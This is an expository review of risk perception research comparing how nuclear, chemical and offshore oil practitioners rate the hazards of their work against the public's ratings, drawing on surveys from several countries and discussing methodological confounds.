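# How practitioners in hazardous fields judge the risks of their own work

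## What the surveys compare and how perceived risk is measured

Risk perception research is the study of how people judge danger and why their judgments differ. It developed in the 1970s around public disputes over nuclear power. Most of it covers the public, but some covers practitioners, meaning people whose job is to build, run or research the technology they are rating. In several fields, practitioners have rated their own technology as much less dangerous than the public has. Researchers disagree about how general this gap is, what causes it, and whether the lower ratings are more accurate.

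A survey might ask "How large is the risk from the nuclear power plant?" on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (very large). An engineer at the plant might circle 1 because she thinks of the shutdown systems she inspected last month and how many of them would have to fail together. A man who lives four kilometres away might circle 6 because he thinks of an evacuation and what his house would be worth afterwards. They may have interpreted the question differently. She may have rated the chance of an accident while he rated how bad one would be, or she may have been thinking of her own shift while he was thinking of the whole town. They probably differ in schooling and income too, and their answers don't show which of them is right.

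### Three comparisons

The claim that practitioners underrate the risks of their work runs together three comparisons, and each needs different evidence.

The comparison between practitioners and the public is the easiest to make but the hardest to interpret, because a sample of plant engineers differs from a sample of the population not only in job but also in training and usually in sex, age and pay. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that then existed. One of their main criticisms was that social and demographic factors associated with risk judgments confounded the results of the more recent studies. The earlier studies had other methodological weaknesses.

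Comparing practitioners with outside experts, who have relevant technical training but do not work on the technology, removes part of that difficulty. If a reactor engineer and an engineer at a bridge-building firm disagree about reactors, a general lack of technical education cannot be the reason. The disagreement must come from something about the job, but the comparison cannot show whether that is detailed knowledge of the plant, which the bridge engineer lacks, or something else.

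Researchers can also compare how the same people judge different hazards. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, describes a survey in which food-risk experts rated the risks within their responsibility much lower than the public did, but rated other food risks at the same level as the public. Swedish surveys of nuclear experts found a similar split between reactors and radon, a natural radioactive gas. This pattern partly answers the demographic objection, since an expert's age and sex stay the same from one question to the next. However, being male or well paid might lower worry about some hazards more than others.

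A group's risk estimates can be tested for accuracy only against recorded harm, such as annual deaths, not against the estimates of the public or outside experts. Researchers have seldom tested estimates this way. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, found only one earlier study that had, in which 15 experts of mixed backgrounds came closer to the true death counts than lay samples did. Their own test compared underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, with university students. Both designs depend on hazards that kill often enough for deaths to be counted. Catastrophic reactor failures and escaped laboratory viruses leave far thinner records, so saying that someone underrates these risks assumes a true figure that nobody can simply look up.

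Rowe and Wright found little empirical evidence in the nine studies that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, also thinks that experts in general resemble the public, in both the level and the structure of their ratings. But he holds that experts judge a risk to be drastically smaller than the public does when they are responsible for managing it. If he is right, a study that asks assorted experts about assorted hazards will find little difference, because it averages a large difference on a few items with no difference on the rest.

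### The psychometric method

Most of these surveys descend from the psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers analyse the ratings statistically. The method arose partly in reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 had used archival data to plot the risks of various activities against their benefits. Starr found that the activities fell along two lines, with voluntary activities carrying higher risks for a given benefit. His critics doubted that voluntariness explained the difference. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people directly about voluntariness and several other qualities of hazards.

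Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated that study with data from 2013 and kept as close as they could to its wording, so their account shows how the method works. Participants received a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to surgery and nuclear power. One group was told to consider the risk of dying as a consequence of each, counting everyone it might kill, and to ignore its benefits. For electricity, that meant including the miners who dig the coal as well as the person who touches the wire. Participants in this group ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky one a 10, and rated the others relative to it, so that an item twice as risky got 20. The average ratings were 77 for handguns, 64 for nuclear power, 56 for smoking and 17 for food colouring.

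Ratings of this kind can differ even between people who agree about a risk, because each rating is relative to a reference item, the safest on the list. Suppose two people both believe that nuclear power kills 100 people a year, but one believes that the safest item kills 10 a year and the other that it kills 1. Both rate the safest item 10, so the first rates nuclear power 100 and the second rates it 1,000. People also differ in how freely they use large numbers. The highest average risk rating was 250 in the 1978 study and 77 in the replication, yet the order of the items was much the same (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order). A lower number from practitioners is therefore weak evidence that they see less risk than the public does, unless both groups used the same fixed scale or at least had similar views of the reference item.

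After giving these overall ratings, participants scored every item on nine seven-point scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber's averages for nuclear power and motor vehicles show why two hazards with fairly similar overall ratings (64 and 50) can seem so different to people.

| Quality of the risk | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 |
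| Timing of the harm | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Control through one's own skill | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 5.70 |
| Number killed at once | one at a time | large numbers | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| Dread | common | dread | 5.28 | 2.56 |
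| Severity if it goes wrong | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 |

Many of these scales rise and fall together. People tend to rate new hazards as poorly understood, for example. Factor analysis, a statistical procedure that replaces overlapping scales with a smaller number of underlying dimensions, usually reduces them to two. The first is dread, which in the 2013 data combined ratings of how dreaded, uncontrollable and catastrophic a risk seemed and, to a lesser degree, how fatal and involuntary. The second is how unknown the hazard is, which covers how new it is, how slowly its effects appear, and how poorly scientists and the people exposed to it understand it. In the 2013 data, the two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales, 47 points from the unknown dimension and 37 from dread. In 1978, the unknown dimension accounted for 59% and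 dread for 21%.

That 84% measures how well two dimensions summarize the nine scales. The share of perceived risk that those dimensions explain is a separate figure, about 60% in the replication, and it was calculated from averages over all participants. Averaging cancels the differences between individuals, which makes the data look more consistent than any one person's opinions. For individuals, Sjöberg puts the explained share at about 20%. He also doubts that dread causes perceived risk, since people may well dread nuclear power because they already think it risky. The replication gives some reason for caution about the unknown dimension too, because better-known hazards received higher rather than lower risk ratings, other things being equal.

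Neither study sampled practitioners. The 1978 participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands. The 75 people whose answers Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed came from an online labour market, and only 33 of them gave the overall risk ratings. Some of the scales also mean something different to a practitioner. On the control scale, respondents rate how far someone exposed to a risk can avoid death "by personal skill or diligence". An operator in a reactor's control room has more of this control than a resident nearby, who has very little, so the two could give opposite answers and both be correct.

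The method also measures perceived risk and acceptability separately. Participants said whether each item could be riskier, was acceptable as it was, or should be safer, and by what factor. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but on average participants wanted them only 1.1 times safer. The average was 7.9 for motor vehicles, which had a lower perceived risk, and 2.5 for nuclear power. An engineer who says her plant is safe enough is judging acceptability, and may or may not think the risk is small.

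### Risk to oneself, to people in general, and of a disaster

A question about risk must also specify a target, the person or people who might be harmed. According to Sjöberg, people rate most risks as larger for others (general risk) than for themselves (personal risk). The difference varies greatly by hazard and is large for smoking but small for nuclear power. In one food study, the order of the hazards changed with the target. The difference is associated with perceived control, the belief that one's own actions can prevent the harm. Where people feel that they can protect themselves, they discount others' ability or willingness to do the same. Sjöberg did not expect the result for information technology. In a 1999 national survey in Sweden, people saw computer risks such as viruses and card fraud mainly as a problem for others, although the two ratings had been nearly equal for most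 technologies in earlier surveys.

Consistent with this, Lo, Jensen and Lee (2025) found in *Risk targets* that people rate risks lower for themselves and those close to them than for more distant others, whatever the hazard.

Sjöberg reports that people seem to answer about general risk when a questionnaire doesn't specify whose risk to rate. This may be a less safe assumption with practitioners, who could easily take the question to mean their own risk at work. An engineer could rate her own risk above the risk to people in general because she works beside the steam lines, or below it because she trusts her own habits. If a survey asked only about "the risk of nuclear power", researchers could not distinguish these cases. The choice of target also affects what the answers predict. Sjöberg found that for technologies over which people feel little control, their demand that society reduce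 the risk is more closely related to personal risk than to general risk. For lifestyle hazards such as smoking, it is more closely related to general risk.

The probability of a disaster is a different quantity again, and a practitioner can consistently give a low figure for one plant and a high one for the whole industry. Suppose the engineer believes that a reactor like hers has one chance in 10,000 each year of a major release of radioactivity. The chance of a release at her own plant over a thirty-year career is then 0.3%. Across 400 such reactors, the chance of at least one is about 4% a year and about 63% over twenty-five years. She could truthfully tick "very unlikely" on a survey about her plant and "more likely than not" on one about the industry. Probability also doesn't measure the damage. Sjöberg argues that once people think an accident is possible, their judgments depend more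 on how bad it would be than on how likely it is. People who define risk by its consequences also tend to give higher ratings than those who define it by probability.

### Promoters, protectors and the candidate explanations

If responsibility for a risk matters as much as Sjöberg thinks, "expert" is too broad a category to survey. He separates promoters, who advance a technology, from protectors, who warn the public of a hazard. An engineer who designs reactor fuel would be a promoter. A physician who campaigns against smoking would be a protector, and so would a physicist who measures radon in people's cellars, even if he had the same training in radiation as the engineer. A survey that pooled such engineers and physicists as "radiation experts" might find an average close to the public's and miss a wide split between the two groups.

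Several explanations could account for the low risk ratings that practitioners give. Practitioners may know more about the hazard and the safeguards against it. Familiarity may reduce their concern, particularly through habituation, in which people respond less to a danger after repeated exposure without harm. They may feel that they or their organisation can prevent an accident. People who fear a technology may avoid working on it or leave, a form of self-selection. Workplace socialisation may also lower concern after people are hired, through training and colleagues. Some of the confidence may be motivated belief, held partly because it is uncomfortable to think that one's livelihood endangers others.

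## How nuclear engineers and plant workers rate nuclear risks

In a study published in 1994, Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg asked 137 Swedish nuclear experts and 1,099 members of the public to rate the risk that Swedish nuclear power poses to people in general. 65% of the public rated it above "very small", but very few of the experts did.

Most of the public saw more risk than the experts, who agreed closely with one another, but about a third of the public gave answers as low as those of nearly all the experts. The cut-off is low, so the 65% includes people who thought the risk was small as well as people who thought it was enormous. It therefore does not measure the share of Swedes who considered nuclear power dangerous.

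Plant staff also rate nuclear risks lower than the public does. Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993), in *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*, gave 428 employees of a Finnish nuclear plant the same questions that earlier surveys had put to the public and to industrial workers. The employees rated nuclear plants as safer than the public had, and a serious accident as less likely. Employees who thought an accident more likely tended to be less committed to the organisation. The wording of the questions was the same, but the plant staff and the public answered them at different times.

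A French comparison avoids that problem. In November 2021 IRSN, France's public institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, gave its annual risk survey to a representative sample of 2,000 people in France and to its own 1,800 employees, about a third of whom took part. *The Perception of Science, Risk and Nuclear Energy* (Gilli, Bull and colleagues, 2024) reports that 65% of the staff respondents rated the risk from nuclear power plants as low or very low, against 28% of the public. For radioactive waste, the figures were 62% and 20%.

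These employees were much less worried than the public, even though their institute looks for weaknesses in nuclear safety. They did not build reactors or sell electricity, so in Sjöberg's terms they were closer to protectors than to promoters. More than a third of them still did not call either risk low.

Gilli and colleagues also ran an international survey for the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD. They reused the French risk questions in an online questionnaire, which 2,008 people completed between November 2022 and July 2023. Of these respondents, 61% worked or had worked in the nuclear sector.

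| Share rating the risk low or very low | Nuclear power plants | Radioactive waste |
|---|---|---|
| International survey, current and former nuclear workers | 84% | 83% |
| International survey, never worked in the field | 75% | 74% |
| IRSN staff | 65% | 62% |
| French public | 28% | 20% |

In the international survey, people who had worked in the field and people who had not differed by only 9 points. Gilli and colleagues had expected a much larger difference, and they suggest that familiarity with nuclear issues matters more than having worked in the industry. The sample is a weak basis for that conclusion. The agency shared the survey link through its own networks, so the respondents from outside the industry may well have had relatives in it or been studying to join it. They may have given low ratings because they knew about nuclear power, or because people who like nuclear power are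 more likely to complete an eighteen-minute questionnaire about it. Gilli and colleagues call the sample significantly biased and offer the findings only as a prompt for more research.

Other results from the same survey suggest how much a sample's make-up can affect its risk ratings. Political views made a slightly bigger difference than nuclear employment, with 89% of right-wing respondents and 77% of left-wing respondents rating the risk from nuclear plants as low or very low. Respondents were also less worried than the French public about hazards unrelated to nuclear power. Only 36% rated traffic accidents as a high or very high risk, compared with an average of 63% in the French public surveys between 1997 and 2022. For pesticides, the figures were 28% and 65%. National differences explain some of the gap for pesticides, which 57% of the international survey's French respondents rated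 as a high risk, but only 31% of them said the same of traffic. Two thirds of all respondents were men, and about three quarters had a graduate degree or a doctorate. Respondents probably gave nuclear plants low risk ratings partly because they worried less about risks in general.

### Medical X-rays and natural radiation

A calmer view of risk does not fully explain how nuclear professionals rate radiation, because they rate some sources higher than the public does. Perko (2014), in *Radiation risk perception*, compared 332 Belgian professionals who regularly worked around radiation with 1,020 lay people. The questionnaire covered nuclear waste, an accident at a nuclear installation, the Fukushima accident, medical X-rays and natural radiation. The professionals rated the risks of nuclear waste and an accident at an installation lower than the public did, but rated those of medical X-rays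 and natural radiation significantly higher.

*The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) describes the same reversal. Most radiation experts see less risk than the public does in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but more in medical X-rays and radon.

Sex, income and education cannot easily produce such a reversal, but knowledge could. Radiation professionals know that most people receive far more radiation from hospitals and from the ground than from a power plant in normal operation, and may rate the sources accordingly. Attachment to the industry could also produce the reversal, since the industry is responsible for reactors and waste but not for radon. Ratings of X-rays and radon can't distinguish the two explanations, because that would require a source that the industry runs and that also gives people large doses.

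The reversal may not hold for everyone with nuclear connections. In Gilli and colleagues' survey, only 9% of respondents rated indoor radon as a high or very high risk, the same share as for radioactive waste. But these respondents were a much more mixed group than Perko's, and the survey had no general public sample for comparison.

### Risks on the job

Nuclear plant workers also face routine risks, including radiation exposure and the falls and burns common in heavy industry. Their ratings of these risks are less unusual than their ratings of reactor accidents. In Kivimäki and Kalimo's study, Finnish nuclear plant employees did not see hazards at work as a sizeable problem, and they rated their overall risk at work no higher than employees of other industrial companies had rated theirs.

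In *Knowledge and Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Employees*, Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (1991) surveyed 236 people from ten occupational groups at two Swedish plants to look more closely at differences among the staff. On average, the participants placed the radiation risks of their jobs at about the middle of a list of risks, so they did not dismiss them. They could still think a major accident very unlikely, because a worker can expect a small dose every year without ever expecting a meltdown.

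Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg found that employees who knew less about radiation and its dangers felt they faced larger radiation risks at work. General anxiety did not correlate with perceived risk. Job satisfaction was more closely related to the conventional risks of the job than to the nuclear ones.

Most participants were satisfied with safety measures at work. The exceptions were mainly people whom outside contractors had hired for temporary jobs. A welder who comes in for a few weeks of maintenance may get less training than a permanent employee and so worry more. The welder may also do dirtier work, or see shortcuts that a control-room operator doesn't. Workers who knew less about radiation also felt more at risk, and they could be right if the jobs that require the least knowledge of radiation also bring the most exposure to it.

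A Korean survey suggests that risk ratings don't always fall as people learn more about a plant. Lee and Park questioned 473 nuclear plant employees, with a response rate of about 79%, about five critical hazards at the plants. Radiation ranked first overall, and managers rated all five hazards higher than non-managers did, though managers presumably know at least as much as their staff about what can go wrong. The two groups may also have been rating different things, since a manager answers for the whole plant while a technician may think mainly of her own tasks.

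### Differences by discipline and employer

Most scientists are experts in fields other than nuclear power. For *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991) posted a questionnaire to scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, two American states with large federal nuclear facilities. The 1,011 who replied belonged to the physics, biology, geology, chemistry, medicine or engineering sections of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The researchers also sent the questionnaire to state legislators and to members of business associations and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. Interviewers asked 1,098 members of the public most of the same questions by telephone. Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, paid for the study.

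Respondents rated the risk of four stages, from producing nuclear energy to storing the waste permanently, on a five-point scale from "extreme risk" to "no risk". The table gives the percentage of each group who chose "extreme risk" or "a lot of risk", the two highest ratings.

| Stage | Sierra Club members | Public | Business members | Legislators | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing nuclear energy | 69 | 52 | 29 | 28 | 26 |
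| Temporary storage of waste | 67 | 59 | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Transport of waste | 71 | 65 | 37 | 27 | 28 |
| Permanent storage of waste | 69 | 56 | 35 | 27 | 25 |

The scientists were 26 to 37 points below the public. The business members were 21 to 28 points below the public and only 3 to 10 points above the scientists, although as a group they had no scientific training. Most of the gap between scientists and the public in these two states therefore also exists between business people and the public, so it must have a good deal to do with income, education, sex or outlook, and not only with scientific training. Part of it may also come from the survey method, because the public answered by telephone and everyone else on paper.

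About three in ten of the scientists saw extreme risk or a lot of risk in temporary storage, so their ratings were not especially low in absolute terms. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also asked how critical it was for the government to reduce the risk of radioactive waste, from 1 (not critical) to 10 (very critical). The scientists averaged 7.66 and the public 8.45, a much smaller difference than on the risk questions. Both groups rated radioactive waste well above their own average for six other hazards, including handguns, coal power and genetic engineering. The scientists' answers also varied more than the public's.

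*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) examined why scientists disagreed, using what appear to be the same 1,011 replies. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. This was part of a wider attitude to the environment, since life scientists also perceived more environmental risk overall, wanted stricter environmental management and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

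It is difficult to say what "the experts" believe about nuclear risk, because the answer depends on which experts a survey samples. A biologist may know more than a physicist about what radiation does to a cell, while an engineer may know more about how a waste container fails. Both kinds of knowledge are relevant to the risk. A survey that samples mostly physicists and engineers will report a wider gap between experts and the public than one that samples mostly biologists.

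Barke and Jenkins-Smith also found that, whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than scientists who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories or as business consultants. Of all the American results, this comes closest to comparing practitioners with outside experts, because some of the federal and private employers in these states handled nuclear materials and universities mostly did not. The comparison is still rough, since the federal group includes many scientists who had no connection with nuclear work, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether employers changed people's views or people chose employers who suited them.

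People who identify with the nuclear profession are at the far end of the range. In *Decidedly Different*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) gave questions from a national survey of the American public to people attending a meeting of the American Nuclear Society, a professional association. The questions covered the risks, costs and benefits of a repository for high-level radioactive waste, the trustworthiness of its managers, and the images it brought to mind. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman count more than a dozen surveys on high-level waste within five years and describe public opinion as uniformly negative. One of these surveys, in autumn 1989, reached more than 2,500 people by telephone, including residents of Nevada, the state the government had selected for the repository.

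The people at the meeting appeared to disagree with the public on most of the questions, and their images of a repository were vastly different. Flynn and colleagues cautiously conclude that industry experts "may have" very different opinions. The caution is justified because an engineer who travels to a nuclear society meeting is probably keener on nuclear power than a colleague who stays at the plant. The survey is therefore good evidence about the profession's most committed members but weaker evidence about the rest.

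### How large and how general the gap is

The surveys use different scales, so their results cannot be combined into a single figure. On the Swedish and French questions, most professionals gave an answer that most of the public did not. In the French survey, the two groups differed by 37 points on nuclear plants and 42 on waste.

The gap looks smaller in a survey that asked mainly how bad the hazard is and very little about how likely it is. *Radiation risk perception and its associated factors among residents* (Sung, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports 2016 interviews with 1,200 people living near four nuclear sites in South Korea. Residents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as that the hazards of nuclear power are extremely scary, fatal to humans and irreversible. People who currently worked in nuclear-related jobs averaged 3.63, and people who never had averaged 4.14.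 The difference remained after Sung and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, trust and several other factors.

Even the current workers tended to agree with the statements, as their average was above the neutral answer of 3. An engineer can think, without contradiction, that a meltdown would be terrible and that it will almost certainly never happen. The sample included only 33 current workers, so the true average for this group could plausibly be from about 3.3 to 3.9. Which plant people lived near mattered more than whether they worked in the industry, with averages ranging from 3.75 around Hanbit to 4.55 around Wolsong.

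In Sweden, Finland, Belgium, France, South Korea and the United States, people who work with nuclear technology consistently see less risk in reactors and their waste than the public does. But all six are rich countries with long-established nuclear industries, and much of the evidence is more than thirty years old. Researchers have also compared nuclear staff with the public far more often than with outside experts, so they know much less about how much of the gap comes from the job itself rather than from education or social position.

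The 49 former nuclear workers in the Korean survey averaged 4.19 for perceived risk, about the same as residents who had never worked in the field. If working with nuclear technology permanently lowered perceived risk, former workers should have scored closer to current ones, but 49 people are too few to rule this out.

Industrial radiographers, who use radiation to look for hidden flaws in metal parts such as welds and pipes, are a clearer exception. *Risk perception by industrial radiographers* (Orton, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2001) compared survey ratings from radiographers in Hungary and the United Kingdom with those of 1,461 British citizens. The radiographers rated the risk of radiation considerably higher than the citizens did. They were not more anxious in general, since the two groups' average ratings across all the listed hazards did not differ significantly. However, the radiographers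 may have been rating the danger to themselves, since they handle the radiation source.

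## How chemical and offshore oil staff rate the risks of their industries

Surveys of nuclear staff rarely separate the effect of training from the effect of the employer. This is easier with toxicologists, who all study the same subject but work for chemical companies, universities or government agencies. If those in industry see less danger in chemicals than the others do, their training is unlikely to be the reason.

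*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) used the same questionnaire to survey 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) repeated much of the study in Canada, surveying 150 toxicologists by post and 1,506 members of the public by telephone. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996), 312 members of the British Toxicology Society completed a similar questionnaire. Only about a third of the toxicologists approached in Canada and Britain replied, so the results may not represent the whole profession.

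### Dose

Toxicologists hold that any substance does harm in a large enough amount, and that a small enough amount of most poisons does little or nothing. Two paracetamol tablets ease a headache, but a whole packet can destroy the liver. The American researchers expected the public to treat chemicals as either safe or dangerous, whatever the amount, and found that most people did. In a shorter version of the paper, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (Neil is Kraus's later name) report that fewer than half of the Portland residents recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. In a later national sample, fewer than a quarter did. People understood dose better when asked about prescription drugs.

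About 30% of the public did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about. If 250 million people faced that risk, it would cause about 25 cancers over their lifetimes.

In the Canadian survey, more than 80% of toxicologists rejected the idea that a person exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer, and 94% rejected the idea that chemicals are either safe or dangerous. The difference between these beliefs and the public's could lead the two groups to rate risks very differently, even if they had the same attitude to the industry. For example, a toxicologist asked about pesticides in food may think of the tiny residue on an apple, while her neighbour may think of the undiluted pesticide in a drum.

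The Canadian respondents also rated hazards from "almost no health risk" to "high health risk" for the population as a whole. The public was more likely than the toxicologists to choose "high" for 36 of 38 hazards. The list included crime, alcohol and nuclear power as well as chemicals, so part of this gap is unrelated to toxicology. But the two groups also ranked the hazards differently. The toxicologists rated smoking and motor accidents far above everything else, whereas the public put ozone depletion second, behind smoking.

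Some toxicologists were wary of small doses. About a third of the Canadians said they tried hard to avoid chemicals in daily life, which surprised the researchers. In Britain, 28% would not drink tap water containing a carcinogen, even at a level too low to concern regulators. Only 32% of the British toxicologists thought gene-damaging carcinogens have a threshold dose below which they cause no tumours, while 76% thought this of other carcinogens. A toxicologist can doubt that a safe threshold exists and still think the risk from a trace is very small, but the public's caution about traces of some carcinogens is not due only to ignorance.

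### Animal tests

Much of what toxicologists know about the dangers of chemicals comes from tests on animals. In a typical cancer test, researchers expose rats and mice to large doses for two years, count the tumours, and estimate what much smaller doses would do to people. The surveys included two statements about these tests. One was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The other was that if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it causes cancer in people. The table gives the percentage of each group who agreed with each statement.

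| Group | Animal reactions predict human reactions | Cancer in animals means cancer in people |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian public | 60 | 82 |
| Canadian toxicologists, all | 66 | 51 |
| in universities | 72 | 58 |
| in government | 68 | 56 |
| in industry | 68 | 42 |
| British toxicologists, all | 48 | 35 |
| in universities | 37 | 39 |
| in government | 50 | 35 |
| in industry | 52 | 30 |

The public and the toxicologists had similar confidence in animal tests in general. Once a test had found cancer, the public became more confident in it and the toxicologists became less confident.

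The toxicologists had scientific reasons for their doubts. In the British survey, 86% agreed that animal studies overestimate the risk to people because some chemicals cause tumours only at high doses, for example by killing cells. But toxicologists disagreed widely about how far to discount a particular test. The British and Canadian questionnaires summarised real experiments on a compound labelled only "Chemical B", and toxicologists judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. Only eight of the 312 British toxicologists matched the verdicts of an official American panel on all four groups.

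In Canada, toxicologists who saw stronger evidence that Chemical B was harmful also tended to see a high risk to society from nuclear power plants. The correlation was modest, but a toxicologist's view of nuclear power should not affect how she interprets tumours in rats. The correlation suggests that a person's general outlook affects how she reads ambiguous data, and her employer might also affect how she reads it.

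### Toxicologists in industry, universities and government

In the American survey, 22% of toxicologists in industry agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals can be assumed to cause it in people, compared with 49% in universities and 53% in government. Neil and colleagues call this an affiliation bias and describe it as a natural, if disturbing, result of scientific ambiguity.

The difference between industry and universities was smaller in the later surveys, at 16 points in Canada and 10 in Britain. Industrial toxicologists did not distrust animal tests in general, and in Britain they trusted them more than university toxicologists did. But their confidence fell when the test found cancer, by 26 points in Canada and 22 in Britain. Among university toxicologists, it fell by 13 points in Canada and rose slightly in Britain.

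Motivated belief could explain this, since a company can lose a product that is found to cause cancer. Experience could also explain it, because toxicologists in industry do more product testing and so may have seen more chemicals that caused tumours at huge doses but seemed harmless in ordinary use. The two answers don't contradict each other, since a toxicologist might trust animal tests to show whether a chemical burns the skin but doubt that they show whether it causes cancer.

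The British toxicologists rated the risk that 29 hazards pose to the average exposed citizen, and those in universities generally gave the highest ratings. The share who saw a moderate or high risk was more than 15 percentage points larger in universities than in industry for six hazards: alcohol, suntanning, nuclear reactors, prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs and chemical pollution in the workplace. Government toxicologists exceeded those in industry by the same margin on prescription drugs, workplace pollution and suntanning. Industry toxicologists did not exceed either of the other groups by that margin on any hazard.

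Loyalty to an employer cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because it includes suntanning, for which the chemical and drug industries are not responsible. Sex probably explains some of it, since women gave higher ratings than men to nearly every hazard and made up 38% of the university toxicologists but 23% of those in industry. The difference was particularly large for suntanning, alcohol and nuclear reactors.

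But men and women did not differ on chemical pollution in the workplace, so sex cannot explain why toxicologists in industry rated it lower. Though this is only one item, it is the best evidence in the three surveys that the employer matters, because chemical companies themselves must control workplace pollution. Toxicologists in industry may also know more about conditions in modern factories, or may think of their own well-run site when they answer. Slovic and colleagues warn that toxicologists with different employers also differed in many other ways, including how much risk assessment and testing they had done.

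Experts outside the industry have also taken chemical exposure at work very seriously. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon and worker exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public put chemical waste disposal and water pollution first. The experts were more concerned than the public about people who handle chemicals and less concerned about people who live near the waste.

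British toxicologists made similar distinctions. Half rated asbestos a high risk, and 20% gave that rating to dioxins, a group of toxic by-products of burning and manufacturing. None rated food additives, tap water or mercury in dental fillings a high risk.

### Senior managers of a chemical company

In *Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998), 19 senior managers of a major British chemical company rated the risks of most chemicals as quite small. Their ratings were lower than those of the British Toxicology Society's members and far lower than those of the Canadian public.

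The managers' ratings are only loosely comparable with the Canadian public's. British toxicologists rated most hazards lower than Canadian toxicologists did, so nationality may explain part of the difference. Nineteen managers from one company are also too few to represent the industry.

The comparison with toxicologists is closer, since both groups were British. The managers' views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government and differed from those of toxicologists in universities. This suggests that a financial interest in chemicals was not the main reason for low ratings, since government toxicologists' pay doesn't depend on chemical sales. A possible reason is that university toxicologists had less experience of risk assessment, which involves estimating how much of a substance people take in. Someone who mainly studies how a chemical damages cells may think more about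 the harm it can cause than about how often that harm occurs.

The managers may still have been biased. They gave lower ratings than the toxicologists as a whole, although they presumably knew less toxicology on average, so scientific knowledge cannot fully explain their ratings. They may have known more about their own company's safeguards, or have reached senior positions partly because they were comfortable with its products.

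### Safety managers in oil and gas

Not all managers in hazardous industries give low risk ratings. In *Risk Perception in the U.K. Oil and Gas Production Industry*, Wright, Pearman and Yardley (2000) asked loss-prevention managers and a comparison group of other managers and students to rate seven hazardous events in North Sea production from short descriptions. The loss-prevention managers, whose job is to prevent accidents and limit the damage they do, did not rate the events as less risky overall than the comparison group did.

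They did differ on particular qualities of the risks. The loss-prevention managers believed more strongly that the risks were precisely known and relatively controllable, and that they posed little threat to future generations. These qualities usually make a hazard seem less alarming, but the managers' overall ratings were no lower. The managers may have rated a blow-out (an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well) by its effect on the crew rather than its likelihood.

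Wright and colleagues suggest that earlier studies exaggerated the difference between experts and the public by asking about hazards of major public concern. The Canadian toxicology survey fits this explanation. Its researchers chose many of the 38 hazards because those hazards had recently worried the public or the authorities. A blow-out on a distant platform worries most people much less than a waste dump near their town, so the public's rating of it may be closer to the experts'. In their later review, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) count the oil and gas study as one of only two exceptions to a general pattern of lower ratings by experts.

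Other explanations are possible. Some of the comparison group were managers themselves, so they probably resembled the experts in income and outlook more than a sample of the public would. The descriptions were also of hazardous events happening, so an expert's knowledge of safeguards could do less to lower the rating.

The managers' role may also affect their ratings. Loss-prevention managers are employed to look for what could go wrong, so they are closer to Sjöberg's protectors than to his promoters. But their role cannot fully explain their ratings, because the staff of the French nuclear safety institute have a similar role and still gave low ratings.

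### Workers on offshore platforms

Platform workers live beside dangerous equipment, and they judge the danger to themselves as well as to the industry. The 1996 conference paper *Risk perception and safety in the UK offshore oil and gas industry* reports a survey of 622 workers on six British production platforms. They generally felt safe but were aware of the hazards around them.

The researchers compared the workers' feelings about major hazards, such as explosions and blow-outs, with quantitative risk assessments, in which engineers calculate how likely each kind of accident is and how much harm it would do. Workers felt less safe about the hazards that the calculations showed to be more dangerous. This is better evidence of realistic judgement than a comparison with the public would be, but workers could rank the hazards correctly while underestimating all of them. The calculations are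 also estimates, so the comparison would not reveal a mistaken belief about a platform that engineers and workers share.

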